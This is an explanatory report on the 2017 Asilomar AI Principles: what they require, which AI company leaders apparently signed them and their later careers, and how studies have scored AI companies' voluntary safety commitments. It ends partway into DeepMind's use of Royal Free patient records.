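# AI company leaders who signed the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, and what they did afterwards

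## The Asilomar principles and what signing them meant

The Asilomar AI Principles are a list of 23 statements about how people should research, build and use artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, drew up the list with participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, and then opened it for signature. Heads and senior researchers of several leading AI companies publicly put their names to these statements, which cover safety, racing, weapons and the sharing of AI's benefits, among other subjects. Anyone can compare the statements with what the companies did next, but how much the comparison can prove depends on what the text requires and what a person agreed to by signing it.

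### The conference of January 2017

FLI had already held a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015, which led to two open letters, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons. The sequel, Beneficial AI 2017, ran from 5 to 8 January at Asilomar, where a famous 1975 meeting had tried to define the limits of biotechnology. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), FLI's own record of the event, lists well over a hundred participants. After a workshop for researchers with FLI grants, the main conference covered largely economics and jobs on Friday, human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) on Saturday, and law, policy and ethics on Sunday morning.

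Company leaders were prominent on the programme. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, gave talks in the session on creating human-level AI. Elon Musk, of Tesla and SpaceX, joined Hassabis on a panel about what would happen if someone created it. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke on the law panel, and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman spoke on the panel about automation and work. Musk was also one of the five sponsors, and GeekWire, a technology news site, put his 2015 contribution to FLI at $10 million.

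A signatory is someone who added their name to the principles. A name on the programme shows only that the person attended, which makes them a participant.

### How the text came about

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and condensed it into a draft set of principles. They then surveyed the people who were coming, collected corrections and additions, and brought a heavily revised list to California. There, small breakout groups improved some principles, added several, and in some cases produced competing versions of the same one. The institute then polled all the attendees on every version of every principle. The final 23 each had the support of at least 90% of participants.

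That figure applies to each principle separately, so it is weak evidence of support for the list as a whole. If ten of the principles had each met opposition from a different tenth of the room, no participant would have backed all 23. Nothing suggests that participants were that divided, but there is no way to check because FLI's account includes neither the vote counts nor the versions that lost.

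Requiring 90% agreement also favours principles that hardly anyone can object to, and some of the people who signed noticed this. In Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who helped to organise the conference, recalled that when people discussed the drafts over lunch, the reaction to most of them was "well of course this sounds good". In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, asked who could object to the principle on safety. The principles did have wide agreement, but a good part of it came from how general they were.

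The principles were public by January 2017, although FLI's page with them is dated 11 August 2017. FLI first posted its account of the drafting on 18 January, and GeekWire reported before the end of that month that more than 800 people had signed. GeekWire's report is the better evidence because FLI has since revised its January post. The GeekWire report quotes from principles 1, 8, 22 and 23, and the wording matches FLI's current page. FLI does not explain the August date, which is most likely that of a later posting, so a signatory's record starts in January 2017.

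*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, is an unrelated document that came out of a different conference at the same site.

### What the principles require

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts: research issues (principles 1 to 5), ethics and values (6 to 18) and longer-term issues (19 to 23). The table closely paraphrases the thirteen principles that bear most directly on how AI companies and their leaders behave, keeping each original "should" and "must".

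| No. | Name | Content | Limits of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Research Culture | Researchers and developers of AI should have a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency | Concerns openness within the field; no explicit duty to inform the public |
| 5 | Race Avoidance | Teams that develop AI should actively cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards | Covers safety standards, not the speed of development |
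| 6 | Safety | AI systems should be safe and secure for as long as they operate, and verifiably so | Verification only "where applicable and feasible" |
| 7 | Failure Transparency | When an AI system does harm, people should be able to find out the reason | No duty to publish the cause |
| 12 | Personal Privacy | People should have a right to access, manage and control the data they generate | Identifies who holds the right, but not who must honour it |
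| 14 | Shared Benefit | AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible | No measure of benefit |
| 15 | Shared Prosperity | The prosperity that AI creates should be spread broadly, to the benefit of all humanity | No mechanism and no amount |
| 17 | Non-subversion | The power that comes with control of highly advanced AI should respect and improve the social and civic processes on which a healthy society depends, and not subvert them | "Highly advanced" has no definition |
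| 18 | AI Arms Race | There should be no arms race in lethal autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision) | Other military uses of AI fall outside it |
| 20 | Importance | Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and the care and resources that go into planning and managing it should be commensurate | No indication of how much care is enough |
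| 21 | Risks | Planning and mitigation must be commensurate with the expected impact of AI's risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones (those that threaten humanity's survival) | No method for estimating the impact |
| 22 | Recursive Self-Improvement | AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves, in a way that could rapidly raise their quality or quantity, must be under strict safety and control measures | "Strict" has no definition |
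| 23 | Common Good | Superintelligence should only come about in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation | Applies to superintelligence, not to the weaker systems that precede it |

None of the 23 principles requires a developer to slow down or stop. The heading of principle 5 is about avoiding a race, but its text is about safety standards, so two companies could develop AI as fast as they liked and still comply if they cooperated to maintain those standards. The principles also don't forbid military contracts or require anyone to release code.

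GeekWire's early report on the principles overstated one of them. It opened by describing a requirement that human authorities be able to audit how an AI platform works, but principle 8 covers only AI that takes part in judicial decisions. Within weeks of the conference, Bill Hibbard criticized this narrowness in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017). He called principles 7 and 8 "much too narrow" because they provide for explanations of harm and of court decisions but not for openness about what advanced systems are for and how they work.

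### How far the wording binds anyone

Nineteen of the 23 principles use the word "should", and principles 13, 21 and 22 use "must". Under principle 13, the use of AI on personal data must not unreasonably curtail people's liberty. Principle 9 uses neither word. It describes the designers and builders of advanced AI as stakeholders in its moral implications, with a responsibility to shape them.

Developers are the grammatical subject of only two principles, 5 and 9. Most of the others describe an outcome, such as safe systems, shared prosperity or no arms race, and leave open whether companies, governments or everyone together must bring it about.

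Dan Weld, a University of Washington computer scientist who signed, objected in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that principle 18, on avoiding an arms race, lacks "any operational form". A race takes at least two parties, and each can claim that it is merely improving its own weapons while the other is racing. Selman made a milder version of the point when he distinguished whether an arms race should be avoided from whether it can be. The principle is even harder to apply to company leaders, because the parties to an arms race are ordinarily states. It is unclear whether a leader who sells to one of those states has broken the principle, or whether refusing to sell is enough to fulfil it.

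The word "must" in principle 21 does not settle what developers have to do either. Lin objected that everything depends on "commensurate", which could refer to the probability of a disaster, the damage it would do, or the two multiplied together. He gave the example of a 0.000001 percent risk to everyone in the world. With about 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected loss is 75 lives, which would justify a modest effort. If the calculation includes all the people who would otherwise have lived in the future, the expected loss becomes enormous and so does the effort. The wording allows both readings. Principle 21 does set a fairly low minimum requirement, that a developer that recognises a catastrophic risk must make some plan for it.

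The list also has no deadlines, reporting duties, complaints body or penalties. Other AI ethics guidelines share this weakness. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an analysis of 21 major guidelines, argues that ethics can be enforced only through loss of reputation or restrictions on membership of professional bodies, and that this is part of its appeal to AI companies. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine, where general principles have a better record. Doctors owe duties to their patients, share a professional history, have tested ways of turning principles into practice, and answer to courts and licensing bodies. Mittelstadt argued that AI developers lack all of these. Lin had made a similar point in 2017, observing that anyone who can write code is in effect a programmer, so there is no profession from which to expel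 an offender. The main sanction on a signatory is therefore loss of reputation, which works only if somebody keeps track of what signatories do.

### What people thought they were signing

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited people to show their support for an open letter and did not present the principles as a contract. Its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) includes the organisers' hope that the principles would provide material for vigorous discussion and "aspirational goals" for the use of AI. FLI also set up a page for debating the principles and told visitors they were free to disagree politely.

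The signatories were individuals, not companies. When FLI announced in August 2018 that California had adopted legislation in support of the principles, it kept to this distinction by crediting the endorsements to "AI research leaders at" Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI (Future of Life Institute, 2018). The distinction was less clear in conversation. In Conn's *Francesca Rossi Interview* (2017), Rossi, a researcher at IBM and another of the conference's organisers, linked principle 15 to IBM's work on retraining people, though an employee's remark in an interview does not bind the employer.

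Rossi also gave a narrow account of her signature. Participants had said at the conference which principles they agreed with, and she thought it important to sign "at least the principles that basically everybody unanimously agreed on". Weld was "a little bit torn". He disliked the wording of many principles and the lack of any ranking among them, but he signed because he thought the spirit was right. Guruduth Banavar, a vice-president of IBM Research, told Conn that he agreed with principle 15 but would rewrite it (Conn, 2017, *Guruduth Banavar Interview*). He wanted the prosperity from AI to be available "as an opportunity to the broadest population". This is a much weaker demand, because a company could meet it by selling a good product to anyone who wants it, whereas the published principle is about who ends up with the wealth.

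Two signatories agreed with principle 19 but viewed it very differently. The principle advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because there is no consensus. Weld agreed with it as a scientist, but it bothered him because he thought it suggested that superhuman AI was coming very soon, which he considered a distraction from job losses and from terrorists misusing AI. Principle 21 made him uneasy for the same reason. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, endorsed principle 19 because he thought people should plan for the worst case, as in cryptography, and assume that AI will become as capable as it possibly can.

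The same holds for principle 20, which FLI quoted back to the laboratories in its 2023 open letter asking for a pause in training the largest systems. Banavar said he strongly believed in the principle, but in the same answer called autonomous AI "too far out". Selman also agreed with it, but thought that some group of scientists should study the problem and that not everybody needed to worry. A person could sign principle 20 in 2017 without believing that extraordinary care would be needed soon, so the signature alone doesn't show that anyone later abandoned a belief about timing. The signature is harder to dismiss once the signatory has said publicly that the time for such care has come.

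It is less clear how the most powerful signatories read the text. FLI's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists fifteen interviews from 2017. Most are with academics, two are with IBM researchers, and none is with anyone from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google or Facebook. The leaders of those laboratories may have had reservations like Weld's or Banavar's, but these interviews offer no evidence of them, and it would be generous to assume them. The fairest starting point is the ordinary meaning of the published sentence, without filling in its gaps.

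## Which company leaders and researchers signed

The easiest company signatures to confirm are those of Hassabis, Musk and Jeff Dean, who led the research team Google Brain, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has named all three. FLI's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), a post about the state legislature's vote of support, lists eleven signatories. It also lists Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and a director of engineering at Google; Tom Gruber, who helped create the voice assistant Siri and worked on it at Apple; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined OpenAI's board that year. The other five are the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the civil-liberties lawyer Anthony Romero and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The post was still online in mid-2026, so the living people on the list have had almost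 eight years to dispute it.

Altman and LeCun are not among the eleven, and neither are Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, or Suleyman and Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis. The evidence that these five signed is good but second-hand.

### The displayed list

FLI's page with the principles has a displayed list, which is a selection of signatories under the words "The list of signatories includes", and a link to a separate full list. The page loads the names with a script, so a plain-text copy of it has only a request to turn on JavaScript where the names should be. One copy of the displayed list from August 2018 survives on a website that reposts material from elsewhere. It has these people from technology companies:

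- DeepMind: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman, Raia Hadsell, Tom Schaul
- OpenAI: Ilya Sutskever, Ian Goodfellow, Sam Altman and, as a co-founder, Elon Musk
- Google: Jeff Dean, Peter Norvig, Ray Kurzweil
- Facebook: Yann LeCun
- Apple: Tom Gruber
- IBM: Guruduth Banavar, Francesca Rossi, Grady Booch
- Uber: Zoubin Ghahramani

A repost is weaker evidence than the original, since a copyist can drop a name or attach it to the wrong employer. This one matches FLI's account wherever the two overlap. It includes all five people from DeepMind, Google, Apple and Musk's companies whom FLI named in its California post, and at least one plausible candidate for each of the five organisations whose research leaders FLI counted as supporters in that post. The candidate for Facebook is LeCun, who ran the company's AI research, so FLI's post gives his signature some indirect support. Rossi confirmed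 her own signature in her 2017 interview, where she explained why she had signed.

Among the best-known leaders, the evidence of signing is weakest for Altman. FLI's phrase "AI research leaders" fits Sutskever, who directed research at OpenAI, much better than Altman, who has never worked as a researcher. The copy is therefore the only evidence that Altman signed. It is probably right, since a copyist would have had little reason to add his name, and he had spoken at the conference and was someone FLI would naturally have asked. But anyone making a serious accusation based on his signature, or on that of Legg, Suleyman or Sutskever, should first find the name on FLI's full list.

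FLI sorts signatories by occupation into "AI/Robotics Researchers" and "Other Endorsers"; the groups do not indicate how fully someone agreed with the text. Sutskever and Goodfellow are listed as researchers, while OpenAI's two co-chairs, Altman and Musk, are listed as other endorsers. A reader who checked only the researchers could wrongly conclude that the co-chairs did not sign.

The listed employers evidently date from around the time of signing, and FLI did not update them as people moved. Goodfellow left OpenAI for Google in March 2017, and Banavar left IBM for the health company Viome later that year, but in August 2018 the list still showed their old employers.

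### How FLI checks signatures

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes two levels of checking for signatures. Every signature it publishes goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by its data team. A signature counts as "verified" only if FLI has also been in direct contact with the person or can link to their public statement that they signed. The same explanation appears with FLI's earlier *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), so it is standard text rather than an account of how staff checked the Asilomar signatures in particular. The explanation is undated, and the procedure in January 2017 may have been looser.

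Email verification shows only that whoever filled in the form controls an email address, and an impostor can open an account in somebody else's name. The staff review matters more for famous people, and FLI was well placed to check most of the leaders here because they had just spoken at its conference.

The Future of Life Institute also invites people to write in if it has added their signature by mistake, but this only helps those who find out. Dean or LeCun would very likely have heard about a false signature, given how often FLI and the press have cited the list, whereas an obscure engineer might never learn that a prankster had signed for them. The checks are therefore more reliable for the few leaders whose conduct is at issue than for the thousands of other signatories.

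### How many people signed

Published counts of the principles' signatories range from 800 to 5,720, mostly because people quoted the count at different dates. FLI has also left two different totals on one page.

The number of signatories rose quickly. GeekWire reported 800 in January 2017, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge soon put the number at over 1,500. *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I* (2017), from IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director had attended the Asilomar conference, gave a figure of more than 2,000.

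Later counts separate researchers from everyone else:

| Approximate date | AI and robotics researchers | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 1,200 | 2,342 | 3,542 |
| August 2018 | 1,273 | 2,541 | 3,814 |
| June 2023 | 1,797 | 3,923 | 5,720 |

The first pair of figures is still in the body of FLI's page after the words "To date", though the figures are years out of date. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the resolution that FLI celebrated in its post, puts the number of researchers at "more than 1,200" as of March 2018, so FLI's sentence dates from about then.

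The second pair fits the end of August 2018 almost exactly. In its California post, FLI named eleven signatories and mentioned "more than 3,800" others. Subtracting those eleven from 3,814 leaves 3,803.

The third pair of figures comes from AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an online archive copy of a second California resolution, which an Assembly member introduced in June 2023. The two figures add up to 5,720, which is also the total at the top of FLI's page.

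FLI's page also links to a letter from September 2025, so the total had not changed for more than two years, even though the page still has a form for new signatures. Between August 2018 and June 2023, the principles gained about 1,900 names, or roughly one a day. It is more likely that FLI stopped updating the count than that people suddenly stopped signing, so the true number of people who have filled in the form is probably somewhat higher than 5,720.

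Politicians have made the signatories as a group sound more distinguished than they are. The 2018 resolution called the researchers "the world's leading AI researchers". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis of the second resolution, repeated that description for almost 1,800 of them and added almost 4,000 "leaders in government, industry, and academia". FLI calls this last group "others". Anyone could sign, and CSER encouraged its website's readers to do so. Researchers have made up only about a third of the total since 2018, and FLI does not check whether a signatory leads anything. The total is a fair measure of how widely the principles appealed, but readers can learn very little from it about the AI companies, for which about twenty names matter.

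### Attending was not the same as signing

Anyone could sign the principles through an open form, but the Future of Life Institute describes its conferences as invite-only, and IIIM put the number of participants in 2017 at 150. Thousands of signatories were therefore never at Asilomar. Going by Conn's record of who took part, they include Dean, Hadsell, Schaul, Booch and Ghahramani. The record is incomplete, because one person in the group photograph is marked only with a question mark. Musk, Altman, Sutskever, Goodfellow and Banavar took part but are not in the photograph, and Conn lists them separately.

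It is harder to know what to make of people who attended but are not on the displayed list. There are at least ten who had, or later acquired, some influence over AI companies:

| Participant | Position in January 2017 | Later connection with AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | Chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Stepped down in 2019 but kept a seat on Alphabet's board |
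| Eric Schmidt | Executive chairman of Alphabet | Left the board in 2019; investor in AI and adviser to the US government |
| Kent Walker | Google's chief lawyer | Became Google's president of global affairs |
| Dario Amodei | Researcher at OpenAI | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and became its chief executive |
| Jack Clark | Policy and communications at OpenAI | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Researcher at OpenAI | Founded a research organisation on AI safety, then worked for the US government's AI safety institute |
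| Jan Leike | Researcher at Oxford and DeepMind | Co-led a safety team at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 |
| Andrew Ng | Chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu | Founded several AI businesses and joined Amazon's board |
| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn | Sat on OpenAI's board until 2023; co-founded Inflection AI with Suleyman |
| Helen Toner | Analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy | Sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 |

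None of the ten is on the August 2018 copy. This does not show that Google's founders or Anthropic's chief executive refused to sign, because the displayed list is a selection and any of the ten could be on the full list. Anyone on neither list may never have got round to filling in the form. FLI had polled participants on each principle at the conference, so some may well have felt that they had already given their support.

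Absence from the displayed list is still some evidence that a person hadn't signed, and it is stronger for well-known people. FLI displayed Schaul, a research scientist little known outside the field. It would surely have wanted to display Page, the chief executive of Alphabet, so it is more likely than not that he hadn't signed by August 2018. The same reasoning applies to Schmidt, but hardly to Clark or Toner, who were not well known at the time and whom FLI could easily have left out even if they had signed.

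Amodei has no known signature. His case is the most important because Anthropic later became one of the leading AI companies. He knew what was being discussed: according to Conn's schedule, he gave a short talk at the workshop before the main conference and sat on a "red-team" panel there about what could go wrong with human-level AI. He then joined Legg on a panel about technical research. He was still an OpenAI researcher at the time, and much less prominent than he is now. It would be wrong to hold him to the principles as if he had endorsed them, or to credit him with honesty for declining to.

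Amodei has signed other statements that are easy to confuse with the Asilomar principles. In May 2023, he, Hassabis, Altman, Legg and Sutskever signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. It contains nothing about races, weapons or shared prosperity. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a call for the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Fortune, 2026). Neither signature shows what he thought of the 23 principles in 2017.

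### Where the signatories went

Many of the signatories have changed jobs since 2017. In the table, "FLI" means FLI named the person in its California post, and "copy" means the evidence is the August 2018 copy of the displayed list.

| Signatory | Role in 2017 | Main moves since | Latest known role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Co-founder and chief executive of DeepMind | Took charge of Google DeepMind when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023 | Chief executive of Google DeepMind | FLI, copy |
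| Shane Legg | Co-founder and chief scientist of DeepMind | Stayed through the merger | Chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind | Copy |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder of DeepMind and head of its applied work | Moved to Google in 2019; co-founded Inflection AI in 2022; joined Microsoft in 2024 | Chief executive of Microsoft AI | Copy |
| Jeff Dean | Head of Google Brain | Took over all of Google's AI research in 2018 | Chief scientist of Google, including Google DeepMind | FLI, copy |
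| Sam Altman | Co-chair of OpenAI; president of the start-up investor Y Combinator | Became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019; the board dismissed and then reinstated him in November 2023 | Chief executive of OpenAI | Copy |
| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla and SpaceX; co-chair of OpenAI | Left OpenAI's board in 2018; founded xAI in 2023 | Head of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI | FLI, copy |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and research director of OpenAI | Left in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence | Chief executive of Safe Superintelligence | Copy |
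| Yann LeCun | Director of AI research at Facebook | Became its chief AI scientist in 2018; left the company, by then called Meta, around the end of 2025 | Executive chairman of his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence | Copy |
| Ian Goodfellow | Researcher at OpenAI, then Google | Moved to Apple in 2019 and DeepMind in 2022 | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | Copy |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Chief scientist of Uber; professor at Cambridge | Joined Google in 2020 | Vice-president of research at Google DeepMind | Copy |
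| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 to 2023 | No known post at an AI company | FLI |
| Anca Dragan | Professor at Berkeley | Joined Google DeepMind | Head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind | Copy |
| Allan Dafoe | Political scientist at Yale | Moved to Oxford, then DeepMind | Head of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind | Copy |

Among the others on the copy, Kurzweil stayed at Google, Rossi and Booch stayed at IBM, and Hadsell became a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind. Gruber retired from Apple in 2018, and Norvig began a fellowship at Stanford in 2021. Two academics on the displayed list, the philosopher Iason Gabriel and the Imperial College computer scientist Murray Shanahan, joined DeepMind as researchers soon after signing.

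These moves have concentrated the signatories at Google DeepMind. Its chief executive, its chief AGI scientist and much of its senior safety staff are on the list, though several of them signed while working elsewhere. Of the four signatories listed with OpenAI in August 2018, only Altman is still there. Musk and Sutskever now run competitors, and Goodfellow works for another. Since Sutskever left in May 2024, Altman is the only one of the four who could have had a direct hand in what OpenAI did.

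Job titles in 2017 can also mislead. Altman did not yet run OpenAI day to day, because Y Combinator was his main job until 2019. Musk co-chaired OpenAI with him and had put more money into it than almost anyone, but the conference programme listed him only under Tesla and SpaceX. Both men signed as backers of a non-profit research laboratory with no product to sell. Both became far more powerful afterwards, Altman inside OpenAI and Musk outside it.

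The copy of the signatory list does not show McCauley under any AI company, and a search limited to chief executives and chief scientists would miss her. But by November 2023 she was one of six people on the board that controlled OpenAI, along with two other signatories, Altman and Sutskever. The board dismissed Altman that month, and McCauley and Sutskever both voted to remove him.

Dragan and Dafoe were academics in 2017, not company leaders, and took part in the conference as outside experts. Fortune still listed Dragan as Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment in July 2026, when she signed "Pacing the Frontier". A head of safety can advise against releasing a model and set the tests it must pass, but the chief executive or the parent company usually makes the final decision. Her signature and Dafoe's are relevant to how Google DeepMind does its safety work, but much less relevant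 to its military contracts or how fast it releases products.

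## How to test a company's conduct against the principles

To judge whether a signatory kept to the Asilomar principles, someone has to connect a sentence from 2017 with something a company did, and then with one person's part in it. Four questions make the connection:

1. What does the wording of the principle require?
2. Did the act come after the signature?
3. Did the signatory have authority over the act, or oppose it?
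4. Is the evidence first-hand?

The answers lead to one of four verdicts: the act is in line with the principle, partly in line, contrary to it, or impossible to judge. An act gets no verdict if the principle doesn't cover it or if it was over before the person signed, because there is then no promise to compare it with. "Impossible to judge" is for acts that may well fall under a principle, but where the text is too vague or the evidence too thin. Each verdict concerns one act under one principle, since a company can honour one principle and break another with the same act.

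### Mistakes that the questions invite

Principle 18, "AI Arms Race", is narrower than its title suggests. Conn (2017) noted in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* that it "specifically addresses lethal autonomous weapons", while principle 5 covers the risks of companies racing each other. Critics of military contracts could mistake principle 18 for a ban on defence work, but it doesn't cover selling translation software to an army. Google's 2025 decision to drop its own ban on weapons work doesn't by itself breach principle 18.

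Other principles are ambiguous even to a careful reader. Hibbard warned in 2017 that, without more openness about AI, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to resolve the ambiguities reasonably. Critics can also abuse the ambiguities by choosing whichever reading puts a company in the wrong. If an act meets a principle on one ordinary reading but not on another, the verdict should be "impossible to judge". "Partly in line" is for an act that clearly does some of what the principle calls for and clearly leaves out the rest.

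A single event is easy to date, but companies often sign a contract in one year and carry it out over the next three. If a leader signed the principles partway through, the earlier work is only background, but the later work counts because the leader could have changed course.

The question about authority is needed because the companies that launch the products and take the contracts did not sign the principles. A chief executive is responsible for the decisions they made and those they could have stopped. A research scientist such as DeepMind's Tom Schaul, who also signed, does not choose the company's customers, and it would be unfair to blame him for the board's decisions. Opposition counts in a signatory's favour if they voiced it at the time, for example by voting against the decision or resigning over it. Regret expressed in an interview years later counts for much less because the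 signatory risks little by expressing it.

A policy on a company's website is first-hand evidence that the company published the policy, but it doesn't show that the company followed it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that, under their voluntary commitments, AI laboratories define what safety means, evaluate whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. Contracts, court records and regulators' findings are therefore better evidence of conduct than a company's praise for itself. A company's admission that it did something wrong is also strong evidence, because the company had a reason to keep quiet.

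A critic who answers all four questions correctly can still mislead by choosing only damaging examples. News coverage encourages this, because reporters are more likely to write about a breach than about a year of compliance. The best protection is to start from the principle and look for acts that follow it as well as acts that breach it.

### How researchers have scored companies' pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 (2024 for Apple). It splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from their text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, becomes four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children.

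Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, 480 pairs in all. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, so a company that kept its word without documenting it scored zero. They agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

Companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment and the body gives 22.9%, but the higher figure can't be right. Each company was scored on three indicators and none met all three, so the five that scored above zero could have earned at most ten of the 48 available points, or 20.8%.

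Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, largely because many companies made no such models and received the points anyway. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a good step even when the company did something that contradicted it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it. A high score shows that a company has documented good practices, but the company may still behave badly in many other ways.

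In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined a different kind of promise, the safety framework, in which a company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. They marked twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for "may consider" than for "will". Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

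The standard was deliberately demanding, but that doesn't explain all of the low marks, because a company that copied the best existing provision on every point would have scored 54%. The third-place result for G42, an Emirati company, needs some caution because the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose.

Stelling and colleagues assumed that companies would do what their frameworks say, and they warn that companies may do better or worse in practice. xAI, for instance, committed in its framework to sharing its models' test results, but it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document usually used to report them.

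A pledge to publish something is much easier to score. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twelve had done so and eight had not. Even this count is not quite settled, because Stelling and colleagues also found twelve frameworks but name only six companies that failed to publish.

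Companies also revise their frameworks, and an old score then describes a promise that the company no longer makes. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Companies published some account of the changes for eight of these revisions, but for 64% of the material changes in those eight, the account did not show what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general topic counts as disclosure. Across all twelve revisions, excluding new commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent document. Companies were less likely to disclose a weakening than a strengthening.

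One threshold in Google DeepMind's policy had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI research as an illustration. The revised version mentioned only "historical rates", but the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Zhu's percentages are provisional because Claude models helped with the coding and only Zhu checked it by hand. The example still shows that a critic should read the version of a policy that was in force on the day of the act, and not rely on the company's announcement.

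The table shows the three sets of results side by side for companies where signatories have held senior posts. The last column uses Zhu's stricter measure, and its figure for Google DeepMind combines two revisions.

| Company | White House commitments met (Wang and colleagues) | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Material changes not clearly disclosed (Zhu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | 57% |
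| Google, including DeepMind | 76.7% | 20% | 63% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% | 86% |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | 67% |
| Inflection AI | 36.7% | No framework | No framework |
| xAI | Did not make these commitments | 16% | Published no account of its changes |

A company's rank depends heavily on what the researchers decided to count. Microsoft is only ten points behind OpenAI in the first column, but it has little more than half OpenAI's score in the second and the worst figure in the third. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind on the text of its framework, but FLI's AI Safety Index, which covers conduct more widely, ranks Google DeepMind higher.

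These scores don't rate individuals either. Inflection's 36.7% is based on evidence up to the end of 2024, but its co-founder Suleyman left for Microsoft during that year.

Building a similar scorecard for the Asilomar principles would be a mistake. The White House text lists specific actions, such as offering rewards for reporting security flaws, and the two scorers still disagreed on almost a quarter of the pairings. Wang and colleagues had particular trouble with broad phrases such as "advancing privacy", and they questioned whether such general commitments mean anything. Most of the 23 principles are at least as broad. To score principle 15, on sharing prosperity, somebody would have to decide whether low prices, high wages or large tax payments are the right indicator, and the score would then reflect that person's economic views.

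Averaging the verdicts would make things worse, because an equal-weight average would count principle 12, on personal data, as much as principle 21, on catastrophic risks, and would let a company offset a serious breach with a few easy successes. Separate verdicts can't rank companies, but a reader who disagrees with a verdict can see which reading of the text it depends on.

### An example: DeepMind and the Royal Free's patient records

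In September 2015, the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which ran three London hospitals, agreed to share patient records with Google. DeepMind wanted them for Streams, an app that would alert clinicians to acute kidney injury. *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024), the Court of Appeal's judgment in a lawsuit one patient brought on behalf of the others, describes what happened. The trust transferred identifiable records of about 1.6 million people in October 2015 and then kept a live feed running until 29 September 2017. The patients did not know about the transfer at the time, and nobody asked for their consent. The contract also allowed Google and DeepMind to use the data for more than direct patient care.

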